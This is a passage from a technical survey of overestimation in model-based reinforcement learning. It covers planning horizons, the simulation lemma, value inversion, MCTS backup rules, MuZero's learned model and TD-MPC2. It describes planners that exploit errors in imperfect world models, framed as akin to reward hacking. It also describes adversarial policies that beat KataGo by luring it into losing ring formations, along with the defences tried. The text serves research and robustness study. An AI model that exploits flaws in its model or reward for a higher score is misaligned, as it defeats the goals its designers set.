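$$E[\max_i X_i] \;\le\; \sqrt{2 \cdot s^2H \cdot H\log A} \;=\; sH\sqrt{2\log A}.$$

One factor √H comes from the errors adding up along a plan, and the other from the number of plans growing exponentially with H.

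For long plans, the best plan still approaches this limit, even though plans that begin with the same actions share some of their errors. *Extrema of log-correlated random variables* (Arguin, 2016) reviews the mathematics for a tree with two branches at each step. The maximum divided by H tends to s√(2 log 2), the same as for $2^H$ independent sums. Sharing changes only a smaller term that is subtracted from the maximum. In the notation used here, that term is $\frac{3}{2}(s/\sqrt{2\log A})\log H$ for a tree and $\frac{1}{2}(s/\sqrt{2\log A})\log H$ for independent plans, and the remainder does not grow with H.

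Take four actions and errors with s = 0.5:

| Horizon H | Number of plans | Typical error of one plan | sH√(2 log A) | With the tree correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 20 | about 10¹² | 2.2 | 16.7 | 15.3 |

Quadrupling the planning horizon only doubles a typical plan's error, but it roughly quadruples the overestimate for the best-looking plan. With discounting, this overestimate levels off once the plan extends well beyond the effective horizon.

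Differences in true value between plans have the same effect here as in a one-step choice. Suppose that true rewards also vary independently from branch to branch, with standard deviation 0.5. Half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage is then real. By the leading formula, at H = 20 the chosen plan's predicted return is 23.5 above that of an average plan, and its true return is 11.8 above. The best plan's true return is 16.7 above average, so the regret is 4.9. At H = 5, all of these figures are a quarter as large, so the longer search finds a better plan but also leads to a larger overestimate of its value.

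No planner scores 10¹² plans. If a planner draws N complete plans at random, the excess is roughly $s\sqrt{H}$ times the expected maximum of N standard Gaussians, so for a fixed N it grows only as √H. For 1,000 plans of 20 steps, the excess is 0.5 × 4.47 × 3.24 = 7.2, less than half of what an exhaustive search would give.

A search that builds plans step by step can produce more overestimation with far less computation. If the planner takes the branch with the highest predicted reward at each step, the overestimate grows by the expected maximum of four errors, 1.03 × 0.5, per step. After 20 steps the excess is 10.3, and the planner has looked at only 80 branches. Pemantle (2009), in *Search cost for a nearly optimal path in a binary tree*, studies how close a search can get to the best path when each branch is randomly worth 0 or 1. Looking a fixed number of steps ahead is enough to come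 within any chosen margin per step, with computation proportional to the path's length. If ones are rarer than zeros, the computation needed rises steeply as the margin shrinks. A planner with a limited computation budget can therefore still overestimate severely if it extends promising partial plans.

Errors that persist along a plan increase the overestimation. Once the model wrongly predicts that the block has slid past an obstacle, it computes every later reward from that wrong position. If each of a plan's $H$ steps has error variance $s^2$, and the errors at any two steps have correlation ρ, the variance of the plan's total error is $s^2H(1+(H-1)\rho)$ instead of $s^2H$. For 1,000 plans of 20 steps, with errors independent between plans, a correlation of 0.5 within each plan raises the overestimation from 7.2 to 23.5.

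Other sources of overestimation can hide this growth. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the predicted return of executed plans with the discounted return that followed. Across planners, the average difference was 2.05 to 2.19 with a 10-step horizon, 2.20 to 2.44 with 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. The difference grew far more slowly than H or even √H. Most of it probably came from the final value, which the researchers had deliberately fitted to be optimistic. The 10-step figures also pool more world models than the others, so the comparison across horizons is not exact.

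### The simulation lemma

A different way to measure model error is by probability instead of distance. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's and the world's distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. It is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002 to bound how far the model can then misjudge a policy's return. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the model predicts exactly, and an effective horizon h = 1/(1−γ), the error is at most

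$$\gamma\,\delta\,h^2.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this is far too pessimistic for long horizons. The usual proof lets the model misplace another δ of the probability at every step without limit, so after 1/δ steps it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions of states overlap. They overlap completely at the start, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap, so after t steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains. Returns can differ only through the rest, by at most 1 per step:

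$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big] \;=\; h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

For δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Effective horizon h | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At h = 1,000, the original bound is ten times the largest possible return, so it gives no information. The new bound cannot be improved, because a simple case reaches it. Suppose the arm earns 1 per step for holding an object, and the model predicts that it will never drop it. The object actually slips with probability 0.01 at each step, and the arm can't pick it up again. With γ = 0.99, the predicted return is 100 and the true return is 50.3. The chance of slipping has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.98, which halves the effective horizon.

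These figures apply to a single policy. A planner's regret is at most twice the bound, because the model's value estimates can be wrong for both the best policy and the one the planner chooses.

Total variation treats a near miss as a complete error. If the block stops at 10 cm and the model always predicts 10.1 cm, the two distributions don't overlap, so δ = 1 and the simulation lemma barely limits the error in the return. Asadi and colleagues chose their distance-based measure for this reason. The lemma is more useful for states that are clearly distinct, such as held and dropped.

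### Value inversion and the safe horizon

A model can misjudge returns badly and still rank policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation by ranking. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π in the real world and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

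Such a pair is called a value inversion. The definition is modelled on an earlier one for reward hacking, where the disagreement is between two reward functions instead of two world models.

The main theorem applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions, and to sets of policies that contain an open subset. Such a set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to it. On any such set, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as the real world does, or either the model or the real world assigns them all the same return.

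The proof uses gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, one of pushing fast and one of realigning the gripper first. Per unit of change, raising the first increases the true return by 1 and the predicted return by 2, while raising the second increases the true return by 2 and the predicted return by 1. Raising the first probability by a small amount x and lowering the second by x then raises the predicted return by x and lowers the true return by x, so the old and new policies form a value inversion.

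Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients point in different directions. To rule it out, the gradients must point the same way at every policy in the open set where neither is zero. If they do, the model must rank all policies correctly, because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so what holds in a small region holds for all policies.

Restricting the planner to policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not avoid the problem, because the theorem covers both sets. The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies, and the paper does not settle which tasks and lists allow a model to differ from reality without ranking any two policies in the wrong order.

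Since tiny inversions may not matter, the paper also defines a weaker property. A model is ε-exploitable if two policies exist for which the real world prefers one by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Adding the two gaps gives

$$\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big] \;>\; 2\varepsilon.$$

Each bracket is at most Lobel and Parr's bound, so this cannot happen if the bound is at most ε. The longest effective horizon with this guarantee is the one at which the bound reaches ε. The paper calls it the safe horizon, and solving for h gives

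$$h_{\text{safe}} \;=\; \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2} + \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,.$$

For ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe effective horizon of 11, and δ = 0.0001 gives 101, so cutting the error to a hundredth extends the horizon only about ninefold. Reducing the error extends the horizon more if the tolerance is a share of the largest possible return instead of a fixed amount. Setting the bound equal to 0.1h gives h = 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 for δ = 0.01 and 1,112 for δ = 0.0001.

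The exploitability theorem does not show how large inversions are. Its proof uses small changes to a policy, which can produce arbitrarily small inversions. If two policies both perform within some margin of the best policy in the real world, their real-world performance cannot differ by more than that margin. The theorem also does not show that a particular planner will find an inversion, or that the policy it chooses will be part of one.

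The safe horizon is a guarantee for the worst case. Beyond it, some pair of world and model has an inversion larger than ε, but a given model may not. The paper illustrates this with a small task that has three states, an effective horizon of 10 and policies with one adjustable number:

| Model error δ | Largest inversion found | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

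The model with the largest error had a much smaller inversion than the one with an error of 0.64, so δ alone predicts poorly how much harm a model will cause. δ is also hard to keep small because it is a maximum over all states and actions. A single action missing from the training data can push it close to 1, where the safe horizon falls to about 1 + ε.

### Why scarce data calls for a shorter horizon

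An agent can plan with a different discount factor from the one that defines its task. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat the planner's discount factor $\gamma$ as a tunable setting, like the complexity of a statistical model. They evaluate the result with the task's own discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$.

At γ = 0, the planner maximizes only the immediate reward. If the rewards are known, errors in the dynamics cannot affect its choices, and without ties only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some possible dynamics, and Jiang and colleagues prove that none drop out of this set. As γ approaches 1, the set includes at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With little data, a larger set raises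 the risk of planner overfitting, which Arumugam and colleagues described.

Their bound on the loss has two parts. Let h and $h_{\text{eval}}$ be the effective horizons of the planner and the task, n the number of samples of each action in each state, and Π the set of policies that can come out best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

$$(h_{\text{eval}} - h) \;+\; 2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{p}}.$$

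The first part is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as the planning horizon grows. The second is the loss from using an estimated model, which grows at least as fast as h². If the logarithm were constant, the sum would be smallest at a horizon proportional to √n, so doubling the best horizon would take four times as much data.

The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose for choosing a horizon. With 10 states, two actions, all 1,024 policies in Π and p = 0.05, using it to choose would give a 10-step horizon only after about 11,000 samples of each action in each state.

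Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated tasks of that size, with $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$. They estimated models from data and planned with different discount factors $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ rose, the estimated model's predicted return for the chosen policy kept increasing, while the true return rose and then fell. With 5 to 50 recorded trajectories of ten random actions each, the best discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, increasing with the amount of data. These values correspond to looking about two or three steps ahead in a task with an effective horizon of 100. Such short horizons probably work here because each action leads at random to one of five states, so a choice has little influence on what happens several steps later.

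The same pattern appeared when the simulator was exact and the error came from limited sampling. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, on a task in which a robot collects rock samples. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

They used cross-validation to choose the discount factor γ without knowing the true dynamics. They split the data into three parts, planned with a model fitted to two of them, and scored the resulting policy in a model fitted to the third. This did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every amount of data. But the scores are biased when the third part is small, because a policy's return depends nonlinearly on the estimated dynamics.

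### What a short horizon gives up

A short horizon can lead a planner to choose a worse option even with a perfect model. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step forever, or earn nothing for ten steps and 2 per step after that. With discount factor γ, the delayed option is worth $2\gamma^{10}$ times as much as the immediate one, so a planner chooses it only if γ exceeds 0.933, an effective horizon of 15. If the task's discount factor is 0.99, the delayed option is worth 181 and the immediate one 100. A planner that uses γ = 0.9 takes the immediate option and loses 81, and more data will not change its choice.

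The performance lost by planning over a short horizon depends on the task. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) identifies properties of the rewards and dynamics that limit this loss when the model is accurate. The horizon can also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is reliable. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

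Many planners make up for a short lookahead by adding a learned final value, and some methods train on short rollouts that start from real states. Both rely more on the value function, which has errors of its own. Longer rollouts replace more of the learned value with rewards that the model predicts, and *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues that they can therefore reduce overestimation. Its method learns from a fixed dataset and does not use pessimism to keep values down.

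A simple calculation shows when this should help. Suppose that the final value is too high by B and that, after selection, the model overrates each step's reward by b. With a lookahead of H steps, the predicted return is too high by

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^H B.$$

The overestimation falls as the lookahead H grows if b/(1−γ) is less than B, and rises if it is greater. With γ = 0.99 and B = 10, the break-even point is b = 0.1. At b = 0.05, extending the lookahead from 3 steps to 100 lowers the overestimation from 9.9 to 6.8, but at b = 0.2 the same extension raises it from 10.3 to 16.3. The calculation treats b as constant, but compounding errors and a wider choice of plans can both increase b as the lookahead gets longer, so extending the lookahead may reduce the overestimation at first and then increase it.

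## Monte Carlo tree search with learned values and learned models

The planners described so far look a fixed number of steps ahead. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) follows some lines of play much further than others, and it uses its own value estimates to choose which ones. Overestimating a position can therefore distort both the value the search returns and which lines it explores next.

DeepMind's AlphaZero uses MCTS with the exact rules of the game and a learned value function. Its successor, MuZero (Schrittwieser et al.), also learns a value function but replaces the rules with a learned model. Comparing the two helps separate errors in the values from errors in the model.

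### Selection, expansion, evaluation and backup

The search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For every action a in a state s, the program stores the number of visits N(s,a), the average value of those visits Q(s,a), and a prior P(s,a), which is the probability that a learned policy assigns to the action.

Each simulation begins with selection. The program walks down from the root and at every node takes the action with the highest score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the score, which closely follows AlphaZero's, as

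$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b)+c_2+1}{c_2}\right),$$

with $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is large for actions with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits add up. The logarithm hardly matters until a node has thousands of visits.

When the walk reaches an action that the search has not tried, the program adds a node for the resulting state (expansion) and estimates its value with the value network (evaluation). Older versions of MCTS instead play random moves from there to the end of the game. In the backup, the program computes a return G for every action on the path, made up of the rewards after that action plus the discounted value of the new node. It then updates the average:

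$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{N(s,a)\,Q(s,a) + G}{N(s,a)+1}, \qquad N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a)+1.$$

After a set number of simulations, the program picks an action according to the visit counts at the root. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in Go, chess and shogi, and 50 in Atari games.

MuZero's model turns the observation into a hidden state, a list of numbers that need not resemble the real state. A dynamics network predicts the next hidden state and the reward, and a prediction network supplies the policy and the value. MuZero trains these networks only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately over five steps. It checks which moves are legal only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of a game. The tree can therefore contain impossible moves, and only the accuracy of the networks keeps the search from favouring them.

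### A tree with one overrated leaf

Suppose the robot arm can either realign its gripper first or approach the block directly. Values are now probabilities of success. Realigning leads to a state worth 0.6. The direct approach leads to a state with four possible pushes, each worth 0.5. The value network estimates all of these values correctly except one: it rates a push that clips the corner of the block at 0.9 instead of 0.5.

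Assume that all priors are equal, that nothing is discounted, and that a push gets the same rating every time the search visits it. When scores tie, the search takes realigning first and the corner push last. The selection formula then gives the following results, with the visit counts in the last column rounded:

| | 20 simulations | 50 simulations | 800 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to realigning | 12 | 14 | 60 |
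| Visits to the direct approach | 8 | 36 | 740 |
| Visits to the corner push | 0 | 25 | 680 |
| Root value, average backup | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Root value, maximum backup | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After 20 simulations, the search correctly favors realigning. It first tries the corner push in simulation 24, and the next 14 simulations all repeat it. From then on the direct approach leads, so the additional search lowers the arm's success probability from 0.6 to 0.5.

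The two bottom rows differ in how they back up values through the tree. An average backup takes the mean over all simulations, while a maximum backup takes the value of the best action found so far. Both rows use the same visits. The best action's true value is 0.6, so both estimates are too high after 50 simulations. The average is lower only because it still includes visits to other actions.

If the network correctly rated the corner push at 0.5, the maximum would be exactly 0.6. The average would be too low, at 0.56 after 50 simulations and 0.58 after 800, because the search still occasionally tries the worse action.

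In a real search, later visits to the corner push would explore the states that follow it. With exact rules, the search would soon reach states in which the block has spun aside, and if the network rated those states correctly, the push's average value would fall. Search can correct a value error this way when the error is confined to a few positions. It cannot do so when a learned model wrongly predicts a clean slide to the target, because the states the model predicts afterwards look good too.

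The prior also affects how soon the search tries a push. If the policy gave the corner push a prior of 1 percent and split the rest equally among the other pushes, the search in this example would run more than 20,000 simulations before trying the corner push.

### Backup rules between the average and the maximum

Rémi Coulom reported in 2006 that average backups underestimate the optimal value and maximum backups overestimate it. The maximum is too high for the same reason as in Q-learning, and the average is too low because it includes the search's exploratory actions. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019) built on Coulom's finding in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* to propose a rule between the two. In *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022) attribute the large number of samples that AlphaGo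 and AlphaZero need partly to the underestimation from average backups.

The 2019 method, Power-UCT, replaces the average with a power mean. If a state has been visited N times in total, and action a accounts for n(a) of those visits, the state's value is

$$V = \Big(\sum_a \frac{n(a)}{N}\, Q(a)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean equals the ordinary average at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. For two actions with values 0.5 and 0.9 and equal visit counts, it is 0.70 at p = 1, 0.73 at p = 2, 0.84 at p = 10 and 0.90 in the limit.

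Dam and colleagues compared the rules on several tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In PocMan, the agent collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and sees only its immediate surroundings. The table gives success rates for FrozenLake and average discounted rewards for PocMan. The power mean uses p = 2.2 in FrozenLake and p = 10 in PocMan.

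| Backup | FrozenLake, 4,096 simulations | FrozenLake, 262,144 simulations | PocMan, 1,024 simulations | PocMan, 65,536 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8% | 69% | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Power mean | 12% | 81% | 29.1 | 53.3 |
| Maximum | 10% | 69% | 14.8 | 15.0 |

In PocMan, running 64 times as many simulations nearly doubled the reward with the power mean but barely improved it with the average or the maximum. The power mean has an extra setting to tune for each task, its exponent p, which was tuned by raising it until performance began to drop. MENTS, an alternative that uses a smoothed maximum, already scored 54.1 in PocMan with 1,024 simulations, but it did worse than the power mean in FrozenLake at the largest simulation budget.

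Power-UCT finds the best action in the limit for any finite p, but the guarantee weakens as p grows. For K actions per state, a tree of depth D and n simulations, the bound on the bias of the root value is of order

$$KD\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{1/p} + K^D\Big(\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With ten times as many simulations, the second term shrinks to 10 percent of its original size at p = 1, but only to about 79 percent at p = 10.

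Nguyen and colleagues propose HAVER (head averaging), an estimator that averages the leading options. It gives each option a lower confidence bound, which is its sample average minus a margin that shrinks as the option gets more samples. The option with the highest lower bound becomes the pivot. HAVER keeps every option whose average is at least the pivot's lower bound and whose margin is at most 1.5 times the pivot's, then reports the average of all samples from these options. A rarely tried option with a lucky average is excluded because its margin is too wide.

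The error of the plain maximum depends on the least-sampled option. HAVER's mean squared error depends instead on N₁, the number of samples of the truly best option, and is at most of order 1/N₁, ignoring logarithmic factors. Knowing the best option in advance would not generally improve on this. If K* options tie for best, every option has N samples, and N is large enough to rule out the rest, the error falls to order 1/(K* · N). Ten tied options then give about as accurate an estimate as one option with ten times the samples.

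Nguyen and colleagues also used HAVER as a backup rule on the non-slippery version of FrozenLake. It earned more reward than backing up the average or the maximum at every budget they tried, from 32 to 256 simulations on a small grid and from 600 to 1,000 on a larger one. Their bounds do not strictly cover this use, because the bounds require independent samples from fixed distributions, and in a tree the distribution of an action's returns changes as the search below it improves.

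These rules deal with noise that more samples would reduce. They would not correct the corner push's rating, which is the same on every visit. The power mean would still be too high, because it lies between an average and a maximum that are both too high, and HAVER would assign more confidence to the wrong rating with every visit.

### What MuZero's model can evaluate

MuZero's training is meant to produce a model that predicts returns correctly even if its hidden states don't resemble the environment's real states. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works in *What model does MuZero learn?* They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and Lunar Lander, where a craft has to touch down safely, and 20 agents on the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic, so they could compare the model's predictions with the exact return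 of any action sequence.

For each sequence, they computed the absolute difference between the true and predicted sums of discounted rewards. For the agent's own behaviour, this error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily over longer ones. The longest horizon they measured was the number of steps the model was trained to predict, which was 10 for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 for Breakout. They then measured the error for every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other tasks. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

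This limits how much the agent can learn from planning, since a better policy has to do something that the current one does not. He et al. used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the horizon was half as long.

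To see what the model contributes to planning, He and colleagues removed the value network from the search and estimated leaf values with random rollouts inside the model. They ran this search with the learned prior and with a uniform one, which gives all actions the same probability. With the uniform prior, planning worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much worse than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior and enough simulations, planning outperformed the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

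The test used planning horizons of up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, far beyond the 10 steps used in training. MuZero normally uses the value network at the leaves of its search tree, so the failures show that the model cannot replace that network over long horizons, not that MuZero's usual search fails.

Besides saving computation, the learned prior led to smaller value errors than the uniform prior in the trajectories that the search simulated in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The learned prior kept the search close to the actions the agent usually takes, for which the model had the most data.

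These errors are absolute, so they do not by themselves show whether the model overestimates or underestimates unlikely actions.

### How much search helps a trained agent

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance. They tested eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100 percent. An agent that used only one-step lookahead in training and no search at test time reached a median of 46.7 percent. Agents that searched throughout training, both to choose actions and to compute what the policy should learn, reached 90.3 percent without search at test time. Most of the benefit therefore came from search during training,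 and only Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) and Go gained much from search at test time.

Hamrick and colleagues then varied the search budget of trained agents on seven of the tasks, leaving out Go. The standard budget of 10 to 50 simulations raised performance by a median of 7.4 percentage points over no search. With 625 simulations, performance was 4.7 points lower than with the standard budget. They suggest that compounding model errors may explain the drop. Across 57 Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that the average score rose up to about 100 simulations and then declined slightly. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training.

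Replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised the median score only about 2 points above the standard agent's when the search used 25 to 625 simulations per move. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but in that game the simulator also gave the search hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

The clearest sign of value errors came from replacing MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries all actions at one depth before going deeper and ignores the prior. Any amount of this search made performance much worse, even with the exact simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search of five steps tries each action once and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This did substantially worse than following the policy without search. Since the simulator made no errors, the value function must have misjudged some of the resulting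 states. Hamrick and colleagues infer that actions the policy rarely takes are more likely to have large value errors.

The same problem appeared more slowly with MCTS. In a simplified Pac-Man game with mazes the agents had not seen in training, performance dropped sharply beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but began to fall only at 3,125 with the exact simulator. Exact dynamics allowed a much larger search, but errors in the value function and policy still limited it.

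### More search and worse moves without overestimation

More search can lead to worse decisions even if every value is exact. Researchers discovered this effect, known as lookahead pathology, around 1980 in minimax search, which assumes that both players always choose the best move. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can also occur in UCT, the most common form of MCTS without a learned prior.

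They studied artificial two-player games in which every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, all moves lose. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability κ, which they call the critical rate. A winning player therefore cannot make a mistake at κ = 0 and has exactly one winning move at κ = 1.

Take κ = 1 and two moves per position, with the first player winning. The table shows the share of positions that are wins for the first player below the good and the bad opening move:

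| Moves from the start | Below the good move | Below the bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

With perfect play, the good opening move wins and the bad one loses. But an average over all lines of play also includes both sides' blunders, which make the two moves look more alike at greater depths in the tree. If UCT explores broadly, its averages come to depend mostly on these deep positions. The difference between the moves then becomes so small that the choice can depend on which positions the search happened to reach.

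Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at κ = 1 even with exact leaf values, as long as the exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for a search of N nodes. For 100 nodes that minimum is about 330, far above the standard value of √2. The theorem shows that averaging over such a game tree can mislead the search even when no leaf is overrated, but it establishes little about ordinary values of the constant.

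Their experiments also covered more realistic games, with noisy leaf values modelled on the chess program Stockfish. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 simulations. At κ = 1, more search led to worse decisions regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves per position or the source of the leaf values. At κ = 0.9, this happened mainly when games had many moves per position and the search explored broadly. At κ = 0.5, it hardly happened at all.

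Minimax search also got worse with depth in many of these games, especially for κ of 0.7 or more, so pathology with noisy leaf values does not require averaging. Nguyen and Ramanujan attribute the pathology mainly to the structure of the games, in which neighbouring positions often have opposite outcomes. About 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, but the rate varies during a chess game and is constant in the artificial games. They did not test whether UCT shows the effect in real games, and they recommend that users plot performance against search budget before relying on UCT.

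### Value errors that survive search in Go

Go programs offer a strong test of whether search corrects value errors, because the rules are exact and the programs are far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network during search, but had no access to the weights. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

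The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically predicts a win with more than 99 percent confidence. The prediction often reverses only one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Later work repeated the attack on improved versions, with newly trained adversaries. The table gives the adversaries' win rates by the number of simulations KataGo ran per move:

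| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The table's results for the two largest searches come from only 50 games each, and the result for 100,000 simulations comes from 40.

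Search probably helps so little because the value network assigns wrong values to nearly all positions on the way to the capture. A simulation that stops before the capture returns another confident prediction of a win, so deeper search adds more wrong values to the average. Search helps only once enough simulations reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. The error also extends beyond one network and one opponent. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

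These games show that a large value error can persist through millions of simulations, even when the search uses the exact rules of Go. They do not measure how much KataGo's own search inflates its values, because the adversary did much of the work of finding the errors, as an optimizer would.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon almost never won, but its win rate recovered after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and found it still failed. They also discovered a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations, but was less effective against larger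 searches.

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence. Over nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary learned to beat the new KataGo. The final version held up against all earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81 percent at 512 simulations. Both adversaries used new variants of the ring, which a human would find no harder to handle than the original.

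A third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. This made the network's design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training instead. A program that always plays an equal copy of itself may stop exploring, and so learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

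## When a value function learns from data gathered by search

KataGo's value network was inaccurate on positions that its own training games rarely reached. In planners like TD-MPC2, search creates a similar gap because it determines which actions the agent tries, and therefore which actions appear in the value function's training data.

### How the data and the target come apart

TD-MPC2 can choose an action directly with its policy network π, or with an MPPI search that the network helps to guide. During training, the search chooses the actions the agent takes, and the agent stores the results. To train the value function, TD-MPC2 draws a stored step and moves Q(s,a) toward the target

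$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

The action a came from the search, but π(s′) comes from the policy network, and the agent may never have tried π(s′) in a state like s′. As in other actor-critic methods, the policy network also tends to choose actions whose values Q overestimates.

Suppose the policy network proposes the fast push in some state, and the value function estimates its return at 14 when the true return is 9. When the arm reaches that state, the search simulates the push, correctly predicts that the block will spin aside, and chooses the slow push instead. The data then contain only slow pushes from that state, so nothing corrects the 14. The error still affects the value estimates for earlier states, because their training targets treat this state as worth 14. The search also uses 14 to score any plan that ends in this state, since its simulation stops before the push.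 It can therefore steer the arm toward the state because the fast push is overvalued, then choose the slow push once the arm gets there.

An agent without search would make the fast push, get 9 and lower its estimate. *TD-M(PC)2* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a small graph that has two end states. From one starting point, an agent that looks one step ahead always reaches the better end state, so it never corrects its inflated value for the other. That value then misleads it when it starts somewhere else.

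Using the searched action in the target would remove the mismatch, but TD-MPC2 would have to run a search for every stored step in a batch, or 256 searches per update at the default batch size. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) had already described the mismatch as "actor divergence".

### How large the overestimation gets

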